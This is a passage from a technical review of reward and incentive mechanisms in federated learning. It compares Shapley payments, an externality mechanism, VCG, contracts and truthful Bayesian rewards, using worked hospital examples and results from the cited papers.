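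In the second example, the hospital with 600 scans has a benefit of 1.05 after payment but a Shapley value of 1.60, so it gets only 65% of what reciprocity requires. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that reciprocity is perfect when clients are identical and contribute equally. But total welfare for identical clients depends only on the total amount of data, so an uneven split of the same total is just as good for the group, and the mechanism has an equilibrium for every optimum. Under their definition of reciprocity as the lowest ratio of benefit to Shapley value over all equilibria, identical clients therefore also score below 1.

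The mechanism also has requirements that a real federation might not meet. At least three clients, counting the owner, must benefit from each client's data, which rules out a federation of two hospitals. Shapley payments let clients find an equilibrium by adjusting their contributions in turn, but nobody has shown how clients would find the equilibrium of the message game in a working federation. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated it directly by maximizing total welfare and left an algorithm for reaching it to future work.

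### When one hospital's data help the others less

The two mechanisms differ most when some clients' data are more useful than others'. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the same costs and benefit curve as before, but C protects its patients by adding a lot of random noise to the updates it sends. C's scans are only a tenth as useful to A and B as their own, while C still gets full value from its own scans and from those of A and B.

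| Arrangement | Scans labelled by A, B and C | Net benefit for A and for B | Net benefit for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 400, 400, 400 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Shapley payments | 552, 552, 562 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 2.12 |
| Shapley payments plus a lump sum for C | 552, 552, 562 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 2.12 |
| Externality mechanism | 383, 383, 0 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.35 |

Under Shapley payments, C has a model worth 0.94 but a Shapley value of 0.57, so it pays 0.38. After also spending 0.22 on labelling, it is left with 0.34, about half of what it would have alone. C would leave, and the other two would lose its payments.

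C does badly because the calculation treats C's benefit from A's scans as A's contribution. When C joins after A and B, its scans earn little credit because the model is already good. C receives full credit for improving its own model only in the orders in which it joins first. If its scans were of no use to anyone else, its Shapley value could never exceed what those scans would be worth to it alone, so C would always do at least as well outside the federation.

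Hospitals with similar data do not have this problem. Alkarmi and colleagues show that a client identical to the others can always label what it would have labelled alone, and the credit it gets for joining first then covers its whole standalone benefit. By the same argument, no client loses if its data are at least as useful to every other client as to itself and no client's data do harm. Alkarmi and colleagues attribute some of the losses in their simulations to clients supplying a lot of value and getting too little for it. That fits poorly with their proof, which suggests that the losers are clients whose data are of little use to others.

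The server could persuade C to stay by paying it 0.30 upfront to cover its shortfall. If A and B each paid 0.15 of this, all three would do at least as well as alone and the budget would still balance. But A and B would then get only 87% of their Shapley values, so keeping C would reduce reciprocity, and the hospitals would still label too many scans.

Under the externality mechanism, C labels nothing, because A and B can produce more useful scans at the same cost. C pays them 0.10 for the model, and all three have a net benefit of 0.78. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that no client does worse under this mechanism than it would alone, provided that every client contributes something at the optimum and nobody's data harm another's model. With their payment formula, no client does worse in this example either, even though C contributes nothing, because a client's net benefit depends only on how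 much useful data it has access to, and the optimum always gives it at least as much as it would have collected alone.

C could reasonably be called a customer here. A and B might object that they each receive only 71% of their Shapley values, while a hospital that contributed no data does as well as they do.

### What privacy costs a hospital

The same example shows roughly how much C loses by adding noise to protect its privacy. Without the noise, the three hospitals would be identical. Under Shapley payments, each would label about 500 scans and have a net benefit of 0.74, so the noise lowers C's net benefit by 0.40. Under the externality mechanism, C's net benefit is 0.78 with or without the noise, because A and B label the missing scans at constant cost and C pays them for the result.

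Which of these is fair depends partly on why C adds the noise. If C is a psychiatric hospital, the law may require it to protect its patients more strictly than others do, and it can reasonably object that a rule that leaves it with half of what it could have alone punishes it for obeying the law. If C is a bank that prefers not to reveal anything about its customers, its partners can reply that it is keeping the value of its data to itself and should pay for theirs. Reciprocity treats both cases alike because rewards depend on how useful the data are, not on why C added the noise.

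The externality mechanism's generous treatment of C also depends on A and B having more scans to label. If they had already labelled all their scans, C's noise would make the shared model worse for both of them, and the federation would have to decide who bears that loss.

### How the mechanisms compare in simulations

Alkarmi and colleagues simulated three clients under both mechanisms. When the clients were identical, Shapley payments always produced more data and less total welfare than the externality mechanism. The welfare gap was largest at β = 0.5, the highest of the three values they tried, and shrank at β = 0.005, where data had little effect on the model.

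They also calculated how much of its Shapley value each client received under the externality mechanism. Under Shapley payments the ratio is always 1.

| Usefulness of the clients' data to one another | Client 0 | Client 1 | Client 2 | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Different, but never harmful | 0.995 | 1.390 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Different, with client 0's data harming client 1 | 0.915 | 3.375 | 0.678 | 0.678 |

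A reciprocity of 0.801 means that the worst-treated client gets 80% of its Shapley value. The 0.678 comes from a case with harmful data, which breaks one of the assumptions behind the mechanism's guarantees. It is therefore weaker evidence of how the mechanism would treat a normal federation.

These results don't show how much welfare a federation gains for the reciprocity it loses. The team reports welfare only for clients with the same kind of data, for whom the externality mechanism scores 1 on reciprocity anyway. It measured reciprocity with β at 0.02, near the range where the two mechanisms produce similar welfare. In the example with hospitals A, B and C, which uses a much higher β, giving up 29% of reciprocity raises total welfare by 11%.

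The team then replaced the formula for benefits with the accuracy of a real neural network. Three clients each had 400 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, spread evenly over the ten digits. When an image cost 0.001, all three clients did at least as well as they would have alone under both mechanisms, and accuracy and welfare were similar. When an image cost 0.01, some clients would have done better alone than under Shapley payments. Those payments produced slightly higher accuracy because the clients contributed more, but the externality mechanism produced more welfare. Welfare under Shapley payments fell further when the team let the clients who would have done better alone train by themselves.

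According to the team's theorem, identical clients should never want to leave under Shapley payments. But the theorem assumes a smooth, concave benefit curve, and the accuracy of a real network trained on a few dozen or a few hundred images may not follow one. The clients also kept adjusting their contributions during the test, which made welfare fluctuate, so they may not have been at an equilibrium. Either would explain the result, and both suggest that the guarantees for smooth curves may be fragile in practice. The team averaged over only three runs. It also gave every client the same mix of digits, so the test provides no evidence about hospitals with different patients.

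### Using payments to decide who should join

Payments can also discourage clients from taking part if their data would make the shared model worse. For example, a hospital that follows a different clinical protocol may label scans in a way that makes the model less accurate for its partners. A server could measure each client's effect and exclude harmful clients, but a payment rule can let clients decide for themselves whether to take part.

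Under the externality mechanism, a client that harms the others on balance pays for the harm. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that such a client does worse than it would alone, while one that helps the others on balance does at least as well as it would alone. Only clients that help on balance therefore have a reason to join. The result holds at optima where every client contributes something, as long as the client in question does not lose more from the others' data than it gains from its own.

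Shapley payments are less precise, because they also depend on how the others' data affect the client. The team simulated a fourth client, varying how useful or harmful its data were to three others. If the others' data slightly harmed the fourth client, Shapley payments compensated it and kept it in the federation even when its own data mildly harmed them. If the others' data helped it, the payments kept it only when its own data were useful enough to make up for the benefit. If the others' data did neither, both mechanisms kept the client when its data helped the others and not when they harmed them.

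A hospital with unusual patients may well harm the average model and still need the federation more than any other member does. A payment rule that drives the hospital out may be efficient, but it raises the same objection as methods that exclude clients with rare data because their updates look suspicious.

### Paying every client its costs

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, by Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, instead assumes that each hospital needs a model whose error on its own patients stays below a target ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A hospital receives a value of 1 if it meets the target and 0 otherwise. The paper also assumes that every hospital could meet its target alone, though at a higher cost.

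Without payments, clients in this game can end up labelling far more data than necessary. Suppose 98% of one hospital's patients have pneumonia and 2% have tuberculosis, while the other hospital has the reverse. Each wants an error of at most 1% with 95% probability, so the model must have seen both diseases. If each hospital labels one scan, the two scans cover both diseases about 96% of the time, and both hospitals meet their target. But if one hospital labels nothing, the other must label 149 scans to be 95% sure of including the rarer disease. Neither can do better by changing its own choice alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though it takes more than 70 times as many scans as necessary. In some games, even the best equilibrium requires far more data than cooperation would, and in others there is no equilibrium unless clients choose at random.

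Procaccia, Shao and Shapira let a central planner decide how much each client contributes. Finding the cheapest plan is computationally intractable in general, but a linear programme gives a plan whose cost is within a known factor of the minimum. With 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, for example, the plan costs at most 3.3 times the minimum.

The planner needs to know how the clients' patients differ, so every client reports how often each pair of candidate models would disagree about its patients. A client could misreport this to reduce its share of the work. Under the proposed remedy, *pay-what-you-contribute*, the planner pays client i c_i m_i + C_i, where m_i is the number of scans the client labels, c_i is its cost per scan and C_i is a constant that does not depend on its report.

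The payment cancels the cost of labelling, so the client gains nothing by labelling less. After that cost, the client is left with 1 + C_i if the model meets its target and C_i otherwise. A truthful report guarantees that the plan meets the target, so the client cannot earn more by reporting anything else.

The planner has to fund these payments. Suppose the plan assigns three hospitals 300, 200 and 100 scans at €40 each, so the planner owes them €12,000, €8,000 and €4,000. It could set every C_i at −€8,000 in advance, in effect charging each hospital an €8,000 fee, and the fees would cover the payments. But if the reports led to a plan with 700 scans instead of 600, the planner would be €4,000 short, and raising a hospital's fee in response to its own report would give it a reason to lie. Each hospital's fee must also stay below what it would spend on meeting its target alone, or it will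 leave.

The paper argues that this shortfall is unavoidable in its setting. It proves that, with two clients and under certain conditions on the planner's algorithm, pay-what-you-contribute is the only truthful rule among those in which a client's own report affects its payment only through the plan. The proof does not cover larger federations, and it assumes the planner knows the cost per scan, for example from an annotation contract. The rule therefore does not solve the hidden-cost problem that the menus of contracts address.

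The rule treats clients alike in that each ends up with the full value of its target, apart from any difference in fees. It does not reward contribution, so a hospital whose scans made the model possible gets its costs back, just like one whose scans duplicated its neighbour's. If a hospital labels inefficiently and spends €60 per scan, the planner pays it €60 per scan, provided the planner knows the cost.

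### When the money arrives late

A federation that earns money from its model, for example by licensing it, can share that revenue among its members, so they do not need to pay one another. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* lists the usual ways to divide the revenue, such as equal shares or shares based on each member's standalone or Shapley value. The server can also pay in proportion to the model's improvement, which makes the budget for a given model quality predictable.

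The Federated Learning Incentivizer is a payoff-sharing scheme for federations that pay their members in instalments as income arrives. It takes account of each client's contribution, its regret (the gap between what it is owed and what it has received) and how long it has waited. If two hospitals have made equally valuable contributions and are each still owed €60,000, but one has waited a year and the other a month, a rule based only on contribution would split the next €30,000 equally. A rule that also counts waiting time would pay more to the hospital that has waited longer.

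This kind of fairness concerns the order of payment and is compatible with the other kinds, since the federation can still use Shapley values or costs to decide the total each client is owed. It matters most to small hospitals, which may be unable to wait a year to be paid even if the final sum is generous. But an income-sharing scheme cannot help a federation whose model never brings in any income, which is probably the normal case for a group of public hospitals.

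### What each rule gives up

| Rule | Payments sum to zero | Contributions are best for the group | Nobody does worse than alone | Benefit matches Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley payments | Yes | No, unless members run out of data | When data and costs are the same | Yes |
| Externality mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody's data do harm | Only if identical members contribute equally |
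| Marginal-contribution payments | No | Yes | Not unless the server returns money | No |
| Pay-what-you-contribute | No | Cost within a known factor of the minimum | Yes, if fees are low enough | No |

Competing banks, which care about who gains from whose data, would probably prefer Shapley payments, particularly if their customers are similar enough that no bank loses by joining. A network of public hospitals whose patients differ has more to gain from the externality mechanism, provided its largest members accept less than their Shapley values. Pay-what-you-contribute suits a ministry that can pay for the labelling and wants every hospital to have a model that works for its own patients.

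All four rules also depend on the server knowing how many scans each hospital has labelled. Under each, a hospital that labelled 300 scans but convinced the server it had labelled 400 would be paid more or charged a smaller fee.

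## Fair rewards when participants can misreport

A reward can be fair for the data that clients report and still give them a reason to misreport it. In the previous section's example, two hospitals labelled 300 and 100 scans, and under Shapley payments the small one paid the large one 0.25. If the small hospital reports every scan twice and the server counts 200, the small hospital's Shapley value rises from 0.55 to 0.75 and its payment falls to 0.08. The shared model does not improve, and the large hospital loses two-thirds of its compensation.

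### How clients can game a fair reward

Sim, Fan and colleagues describe several such strategies in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026). Copying data raises any score that grows with the amount of data. It also raises information gain, the measure used in the 2020 scheme that gave members models of different quality, because the calculation counts each copy as new evidence.

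Another weakness of information gain is that, for the models in that scheme, it depends on the inputs, such as scans, and not on the labels. A hospital could attach random labels to its scans and keep its full credit while making the model worse for everyone else. It might do this to protect its patients' privacy, and a bank might mislabel its own data to hold back a rival.

Clients that know the test set can trim their data to match it. If the test set contained only adults, a hospital could leave out its scans of children, and its score might rise while the model became less useful for children. Sim and colleagues point out a similar problem with CGSV, which scores clients by the direction of their updates. A client can raise its score by submitting only the most common class, leaving out rare cases that nobody else has.

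A client can also pose as several. If two hospitals have identical data, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. If one registers under two names and submits its data twice, each of the three clients gets a third, so that hospital gets two-thirds.

Finally, a client can overstate its costs to profit from a rule that reimburses labelling.

### Four conditions and the rewards that meet them

Sim and colleagues look for rewards that are fair and also make honesty the best policy. They call rewards fair if they meet four conditions. Two are the null player axiom of the Shapley value, which they call *uselessness*, and its *symmetry* axiom. The other two compare what a client would get under different sets of submissions:

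- *monotonicity*: if a client's data add at least as much to every group as they would have under a different set of submissions, its reward is at least as high;
- *strict monotonicity*: if they also add more to at least one group, its reward is higher.

Unlike Shapley values, the rewards need not add up to the value of the full federation, so more rules qualify. Sim and colleagues use *semivalues*, which are weighted sums of what a client adds to each group:

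φ_i = Σ_C w_|C| × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where C runs over the groups without client i. The weight w_|C| depends only on the size of the group. No weight is negative, and together the weights of all the groups add up to 1.

All semivalues meet the first three conditions, and those that give every group size a positive weight also meet the fourth, strict monotonicity. Standalone value and leave-one-out value are semivalues, but they fail strict monotonicity because each puts all its weight on one group size. Hospital C from the earlier example has a standalone value of 10 points, however much its data help A and B. The Shapley value meets this condition because it gives every group size the same total weight. Giving every individual group the same weight instead would also meet it. A and B would then get 12.5 points each and C 11.5, close to their Shapley values of 12.33 and 11.33.

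### Paying for good predictions of hidden cases

A semivalue is only as hard to game as the function v that values each group's data. Sim and colleagues base v on a validation set that a trusted mediator keeps hidden from the clients. They use Bayesian models, which start from an agreed initial belief, update it with data and give a probability for every possible outcome. The value of a group's data D_C is

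v(D_C) = log p(T | D_C) − log p(T),

where T is the hidden set. In other words, the data are worth more if they lead the model to give a higher probability to what actually happened to the hidden patients.

Suppose the hidden set contains one patient. Before seeing any data, the model gives that patient a 50% chance of heart disease. The hospital's true data would raise this to 80%, so 80% is also the hospital's best estimate. The table shows what the hospital can expect if it submits those data, withholds some or sends several copies.

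| Submission | Model's probability of disease | Value if the patient has the disease | Value if not | Value the hospital expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 80% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
| Some data withheld | 65% | 0.26 | −0.36 | 0.14 |
| Several copies | 95% | 0.64 | −2.30 | 0.05 |

Copies make the model overconfident, and the logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Accuracy would be the same for all three submissions, because the model predicts disease in each case.

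### Why honesty pays when the others are honest

The proof extends this example to any hidden set and then to groups.

1. A hospital doesn't know the hidden set T, so it has to estimate it. Under the agreed model, its true data D* give each possible T the probability p(T | D*).
2. If it submits other data D, the value it expects is the sum over all possible T of p(T | D*) × log p(T | D), minus a term that it cannot influence.
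3. The expected value of honesty minus that of the lie is the sum of p(T | D*) × log [ p(T | D*) / p(T | D) ]. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only if both submissions lead to the same predictions.
4. The same holds inside a group. Whatever data the other members have, the best prediction comes from combining them with the hospital's true data, provided that the others' data are also true.
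5. The hospital's semivalue adds up terms of the form v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C). Its submission affects only the first part of each term, and honesty makes the expected value of that part as large as possible. Since no weight is negative, honesty also maximizes the expected semivalue.

Honest reporting by all clients is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Other equilibria may exist, but with Shapley values none gives the clients a higher expected total. Lying also cannot improve a client's expected position relative to another client, because it lowers the liar's expected semivalue by at least as much as anyone else's.

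Fairness is the reason for step 4. If the mediator rewarded each client only for its standalone value, honesty would be each client's best strategy whatever the others did. But this would over-reward redundant data. In one test, a client with 250 data points that another client also held had a standalone value of 0.135, while a client with 300 unique points had 0.131. The Shapley value ranked them the other way, at 0.042 and 0.049 respectively.

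The proof also assumes that a client cares only about its reward. A bank that gains more from a rival's bad model than it loses in payments would still have a reason to spoil its own data.

### What the guarantee requires

Sim and colleagues rely on four main assumptions:

- All clients agree on a Bayesian model, including the initial belief and how each client's data relate to what the model is estimating. A hospital with a noisier scanner can declare this without altering its data.
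- The clients believe that the hidden set fits that model and that the mediator won't leak it.
- Each client believes that the others' data fit the model too, which is reasonable if it expects them to be honest.
- Each client makes one submission. The mediator can enforce this by checking business registrations, and other researchers have designed a version of the Shapley value that removes the gain from cloning.

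Honesty here means submitting data that capture what the hospital knows. A hospital is still honest if it removes faulty scans or adds rotated copies that it knows have the same label.

A limited budget weakens the guarantee because the values have no upper limit. If the mediator divided everyone's semivalue by the highest one, a client's data would also affect the divisor, and the proof would no longer work. Sim and colleagues instead fix the scale in advance and cap the reward. In their test with a cap, a client that submitted three copies of its data could earn as much as an honest one, so honesty was no longer strictly better.

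A cap can even give a hospital a higher expected reward for withholding data than for reporting honestly. If the reward in the one-patient example could not exceed 0.30, the honest hospital would expect 0.06 and the one that withheld data would still expect 0.14. A cautious submission rarely reaches the cap and loses less when the prediction is wrong.

Protecting clients from losses creates the opposite problem, because it attracts clients with nothing to offer. Suppose a hospital with no data invents some that push the model's prediction to 80%, although it has no reason to think the chance is above 50%. The hospital would lose 0.22 on average, but if the mediator promised that nobody would have to pay, it would gain 0.24 on average.

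Without a validation set, the mediator can test clients on one another's data. It splits each client's data into a training part and a test part, then sets each client's reward to the sum of its semivalues on the other clients' test parts. It has to leave out the client's own test part, because otherwise a client could invent cases that only it can predict. This exclusion weakens symmetry, because two equally useful clients face different tests and may get different rewards. The method also exposes honest clients to other clients' misreporting. In the experiments, one client's mislabelled test part lowered the honest clients' rewards.

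### How well honesty paid in experiments

The main experiments used three clients and four datasets: artificial data, heart disease records, power plant readings and images of blood cells. Two clients always stayed honest. The third was honest in some runs, and in others it submitted half its data, corrupted the labels, corrupted the inputs, submitted three copies of its data, or added invented cases with wrong labels.

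Reporting honestly earned the most on three of the four datasets. On the blood cell images, submitting three copies earned slightly more, because the agreed model had started out too uncertain and the copies made it suitably confident.

The penalty for copying data was small even where honest reporting gave the highest value. With 20 clients and artificial data, the average Shapley value was 0.01608 for an honest client and 0.01605 for one that submitted three copies. Submitting half the data cut the value to 0.011, and inventing cases made it negative. The mechanism therefore gives clients a clear incentive not to damage or withhold data, but hardly any not to duplicate them.

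The results also depended on clean validation labels. When the team added enough noise to the validation set, withholding or corrupting data sometimes earned a higher reward than honest participation, because a less confident model fits noisy labels better. Radiologists often disagree about where a lesion ends, so a hospital network would have to label its hidden validation set with unusual care.

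### What pooling the data leaves unsolved

In this setting, clients give their data, or summary statistics, to a mediator that can fit a model for every group. Sim and colleagues leave truthfulness in federated learning to future work. A federated server receives only weights, and secure aggregation hides each client's weights from it. Most federations train ordinary neural networks, which the proof does not cover because they are not Bayesian.

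Training also takes many rounds, so clients can change their behaviour as they learn. If the server published scores after each round, clients could gradually work out what does well on the hidden set. Using models as rewards brings back the budget problem, because no reward can be better than the model trained on everyone's data.

### Truthful reports of costs

A hidden test set gives no information about what a scan costs to label. The standard remedy for misreported costs is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which pays each participant its reported cost plus the amount its presence adds to the total surplus (the group's revenue minus everyone's costs).

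Suppose a federation earns €100,000 if any one of three hospitals labels a set of scans, and the work would cost them €40,000, €55,000 and €70,000. The server chooses the first hospital, for a surplus of €60,000. Without that hospital the surplus would be €45,000, so the server pays it €55,000, which is its cost of €40,000 plus the €15,000 it adds to the surplus. Claiming a cost of €50,000 would not change its pay, and claiming €60,000 would lose it the contract. Under this payment rule, a participant's profit equals the total surplus minus an amount it cannot influence, so it wants the server to choose the plan with the highest surplus, and the server can be sure of doing that only if it knows the true costs.

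Cong, Yu and colleagues adapt this idea in *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (2020). Each client reports its costs and the quality of its data (a measure that includes quantity). The server decides how much data to accept from each client, calculates the VCG payments and then adjusts them to be fairer. One part of the adjustment depends only on other clients' reports, so it does not affect what a client chooses to report. The other part rises with the client's own reported quality.

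The second part is safe only under Cong and colleagues' assumption that clients cannot report better data than they have. The mechanism therefore deals with overstated costs and withheld data, but not with duplicated or invented data.

VCG payments can also exceed the revenue. If the €100,000 project needed two hospitals that each spent €40,000, and neither could be replaced, each would receive €60,000 and the server would be €20,000 short. If the server knew that no hospital's cost could exceed €45,000, it could pay each of them €45,000 and stay within the revenue. Cong and colleagues prove more generally that participation and a balanced budget are compatible if, for every possible set of clients, the surplus covers the sum of the amounts by which it would fall if each client in turn were the worst possible type. This condition is easier to meet when the server knows more about the clients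 in advance.

The team trained a neural network to find adjustments that kept unfairness, losses to clients and budget deficits small. It defined unfairness as zero when every client gets the same price per unit of data quality, and says that equal pricing is incompatible with the other two aims. The test used ten simulated clients and made-up revenue and cost functions.

The results are not very fair. When all ten clients had the same low cost, the one with the least data received 0.98 per unit of quality and the one with the most received 0.39. When they all had a higher cost of 0.6, the server accepted data in the order the clients were listed, from the least data to the most. It rejected data from the five clients with the most, who got about 0.35 each, while one with less received 1.55.

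Clients also received about 0.35 when the server rejected their data because their costs were too high. A clinic that registered under two names would probably collect that sum twice.

### Misreported fairness to patients

A federation may also want to reward clients whose models treat demographic groups alike. The server usually cannot measure this because it doesn't see patients' characteristics, so clients must report it themselves. *OursFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why such reports are unreliable. In their model, a client's fairness score is 1 minus the measured bias of its predictions. The server sets aside a reward for each combination of fairness score and cost, and clients that report the same combination share that reward in proportion to their data. At equilibrium, all clients claim the highest fairness score.

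Their remedy is a menu of contracts, one for each pair of fairness score and cost, which they call a privacy pair-based contract. Each contract asks for an amount of data z and offers a reward r, and a client with a fairness score of f and a cost of c per unit of data gains f × r − c × z. Suppose two clients both have a cost of 1, but their fairness scores are 1 and 0.5. The menu could offer the fairer client a contract with z = 3 and r = 4 and the other client one with z = 1 and r = 2. The less fair client gains 0 from its own contract and would gain 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1 from the other, so it has no reason to lie about its score.

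This works only if the server multiplies the reward by the client's true fairness score, which it cannot observe. If it used the reported score, the less fair client would get 4 − 3 = 1 by lying. The client's choice of contract cannot reveal the score either, because that choice depends only on the ratio of the client's cost to its fairness score. For example, a client with half the cost and half the fairness score of another ranks all the contracts in the same order.

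The experiments do not test whether clients tell the truth. The test on distrust shows how much data and reward the formula assigns to 100 types of client, but no simulated client chooses between contracts. There is better evidence for the server's method of combining models, which gives more weight to clients with high fairness scores. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, this method reduced bias from 0.29 to 0.12 and accuracy from 84% to 80%, compared with weighting clients by data alone. Xin and colleagues also smooth the bias estimates to make clients less likely to misreport by accident when the data is disturbed.

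### Detecting clients that game the score

If the server cannot make honesty the best strategy for clients, it has to look for cheating. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, define gaming as behaviour that raises the score the server sees without making the model more useful. Their *price of gaming* is the share of the model's usefulness lost compared with a federation of honest clients.

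They trained a model on pictures of clothing with 30 clients, 30% of whom ignored five of the ten classes and tuned their training to a public test of the other five. The score on the public test rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, and accuracy over all ten classes rose from 87.7% to 88.8%. Accuracy on the five neglected classes fell from 89.8% to 86.2%, a price of gaming of 4%. Judged only by the public score and overall accuracy, the model would have appeared to improve.

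Relying more on private tests did not solve the problem in a simpler simulation. When Kim and colleagues cut the weight of the public score from 100% to 20%, the gap between the score and the model's real usefulness shrank from 0.058 to 0.011. But usefulness also fell, from 0.341 to 0.309, and fewer clients took part. Raising the penalties fivefold increased usefulness from 0.316 to 0.340, still far below the 0.952 that honest clients achieved.

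Penalties must also be low enough not to deter honest cooperation. Kim and colleagues argue that the lowest penalty that deters gaming is never higher than the highest one that still allows cooperation, but their proof does not establish this. Suppose a hospital gains €10,000 by cheating and the server catches it one time in ten. The fine must then exceed €100,000 to deter cheating. If two honest hospitals save €2,000 each by sharing a labelling method, and the server mistakes their similar updates for cheating one time in ten, any fine above €20,000 would deter them from sharing it.

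A server can audit only some of its clients. Kim and colleagues tested how well auditing a random sample estimates the price of gaming. The estimate typically varied between samples by about 0.022 when a tenth of clients were audited, which is large next to a price of 0.04, and by 0.006 when half were audited. They also propose selecting clients one at a time, each time adding the one whose audit would reduce gaming most. If each further audit helps less than the one before, this method achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

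Privacy protection makes gaming harder to detect. When the team added noise to clients' updates, the harm from gaming rose from 0.054 to 0.063 at the highest noise level. The team's reported "price of gaming" doubled from 5.5% to 11%, but most of that increase came from the noise itself, which made the model worse even when every client was honest.

The simulated clients were either honest or dishonest throughout, and none adapted to the audits or posed as several clients. A consortium of hospitals can check who its members are before they join, but a federation of phones usually cannot.

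## Why few studies treat fairness and incentives together

Many papers on federated learning mention both fairness and incentives, but few prove a fairness property and an incentive property of the same mechanism. In 2021, *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* covered reward distribution as one of four areas of fairness research. Tu and colleagues and *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* both list fairness among the properties an incentive mechanism should have, alongside truthful reporting and individual rationality. Under their definitions, however, a mechanism is fair if it optimises a fairness function its designer chose in advance, so the designer can always pick a convenient one.

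The survey by Mukhtiar and colleagues uses the label "fair incentive mechanism" just as loosely, for two different methods. One is the algorithm for the proportional veto core, which pays nobody and treats clients' data as fixed. The other, RRAFL, is an auction in which clients bid to do the work and the server rewards them according to their bids and reputations, within a limited budget. Counting papers by label would therefore overestimate how often researchers analyse both topics.

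### How rare the combination is

None of these surveys reports how many mechanisms have both kinds of proof. In a separate review, Taik and colleagues placed 26 of their 121 papers (21%) under collaborative fairness, although they also describe the share as almost a third, which does not match their count. Even in research on fairness, then, most papers do not study rewards.

*Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks* (2022) covers 40 systems that combine federated learning with a blockchain and reward clients for taking part. Twelve include a mathematical analysis of their incentives, and three divide rewards by Shapley value. According to the review's tables, no system does both. The review is four years old and covers only systems with a blockchain, so it cannot show how many other systems do both.

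The most direct evidence comes from Sim and colleagues, who compared their 2026 mechanism with nine earlier works on valuing data. Seven of the nine meet the paper's fairness conditions and two reward truthful reporting, but none does both. Three of the seven provably give participants a reason to misreport.

One of the two truthful methods, published by Chen and colleagues in 2020, is an example of a truthful rule that can be unfair. It pays each source according to how much its data raise the probability that a model assigns to the other sources' data. If there are two hospitals, with data A and B, each receives log [ p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B)) ]. A hospital with 50 scans would therefore earn as much as its partner with 5,000.

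Sim and colleagues chose the comparison to show what was new about their own work, not to survey the field, and it considers only one incentive property, truthfulness. Combining fairness and incentives is less rare if the incentive property is a stable outcome when clients choose how much to contribute. The Shapley payments of Murhekar and colleagues have that property and are reciprocally fair. The 2020 scheme that gave members models of different quality also combined a fair reward with a limit that kept groups from leaving. Proofs that a fair reward also makes honesty each client's best strategy remain very rare.

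### Different questions and different assumptions

Much of the gap comes from simplifying assumptions about clients. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* reports that studies commonly assume that data owners always accept an invitation to join, that clients are honest, that their data stay the same throughout training, and that there is only one federation they could join. Under these assumptions clients have no choices to make, so the only open question is how to treat them fairly.

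Dropping the assumptions is not especially hard. Murhekar and colleagues kept the Shapley value, which others had applied to fixed datasets, but let clients choose how much data to supply. This suggests that many fairness researchers leave out incentives because of how they frame the problem, not because the mathematics prevents it.

Researchers who design contracts usually start from the server's interests. Nguyen and colleagues maximize the cloud server's utility, subject to constraints on participation, truthful choice and budget. They compare their contract with 11 earlier incentive mechanisms on five features, such as whether each one deals with hidden information, but fairness is not one of them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* likewise treats better training performance as the final goal of incentive design. When a contract is designed to maximize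 the server's profit, adding a fairness requirement can only lower that profit or leave it unchanged, so a designer has no reason to add one unless clients would otherwise refuse to join.

Some incentive researchers aim for total welfare instead. In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, clients adjust the size of their datasets in every round until they approach an equilibrium. When there are several, an extended version of the algorithm steers clients towards one chosen for its welfare. The same step could perhaps select the equilibrium that shares the work most fairly, if the fairness measure had a suitable mathematical form.

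The two groups also tend to study different federations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* found in 2021 that most incentive studies dealt with phones and other devices and neglected institutions. Contribution fairness matters most to institutions, which may compete with one another. There are signs of the same split in the blockchain review, although the kind of federation was unstated for most of its 40 systems. Of the 12 systems with a mathematical analysis of incentives, three were designed for devices and one for institutions. Two of the three systems that used Shapley values were for institutions.

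This division has practical reasons. Menus of contracts suit phones better than hospitals, because a server needs many clients to estimate how common each type of client is. Scoring contributions suits hospitals better, because a phone may take part only once. These reasons are weaker than they were in 2021, since accuracy shaping, *Paid with Models* and the externality mechanism all suit institutions such as hospitals.

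### Is the combination too costly or impossible?

Calculating Shapley values can take a lot of computation, but this is a poor explanation for why few studies of institutions treat fairness and incentives together, because federations of institutions tend to be small. *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data* (Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues, 2022) found 13 studies in which separate institutions had actually trained a model together, excluding simulations. The median federation had five sites, and only one had more than 16. Five hospitals can form only 31 groups, so a server could value every group exactly, even if it had to train a model for each. For larger federations, Sim and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate from a sample of groups preserves both fairness and truthfulness on average.

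Disagreement about what fairness means is a bigger obstacle, since a proof needs a single definition. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* lists seven notions and argues against ranking them because each serves different people. Taik and colleagues give the example of banks that train a shared model to detect fraud. Fairness could mean equal accuracy for every bank, equal accuracy for every group of customers within each bank, or rewards based on each bank's contribution. Rewarding contribution may penalize a bank whose customers mostly belong to a minority, so a mechanism proven fair in one sense can be unfair in another.

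Taik and colleagues also question whether protecting against free-riders is a matter of fairness. They see it as closer to defending a system against attack, and object that collaborative fairness schemes present the exclusion of weak contributors as just. On that view, much of the research that combines fairness and incentives is not about fairness.

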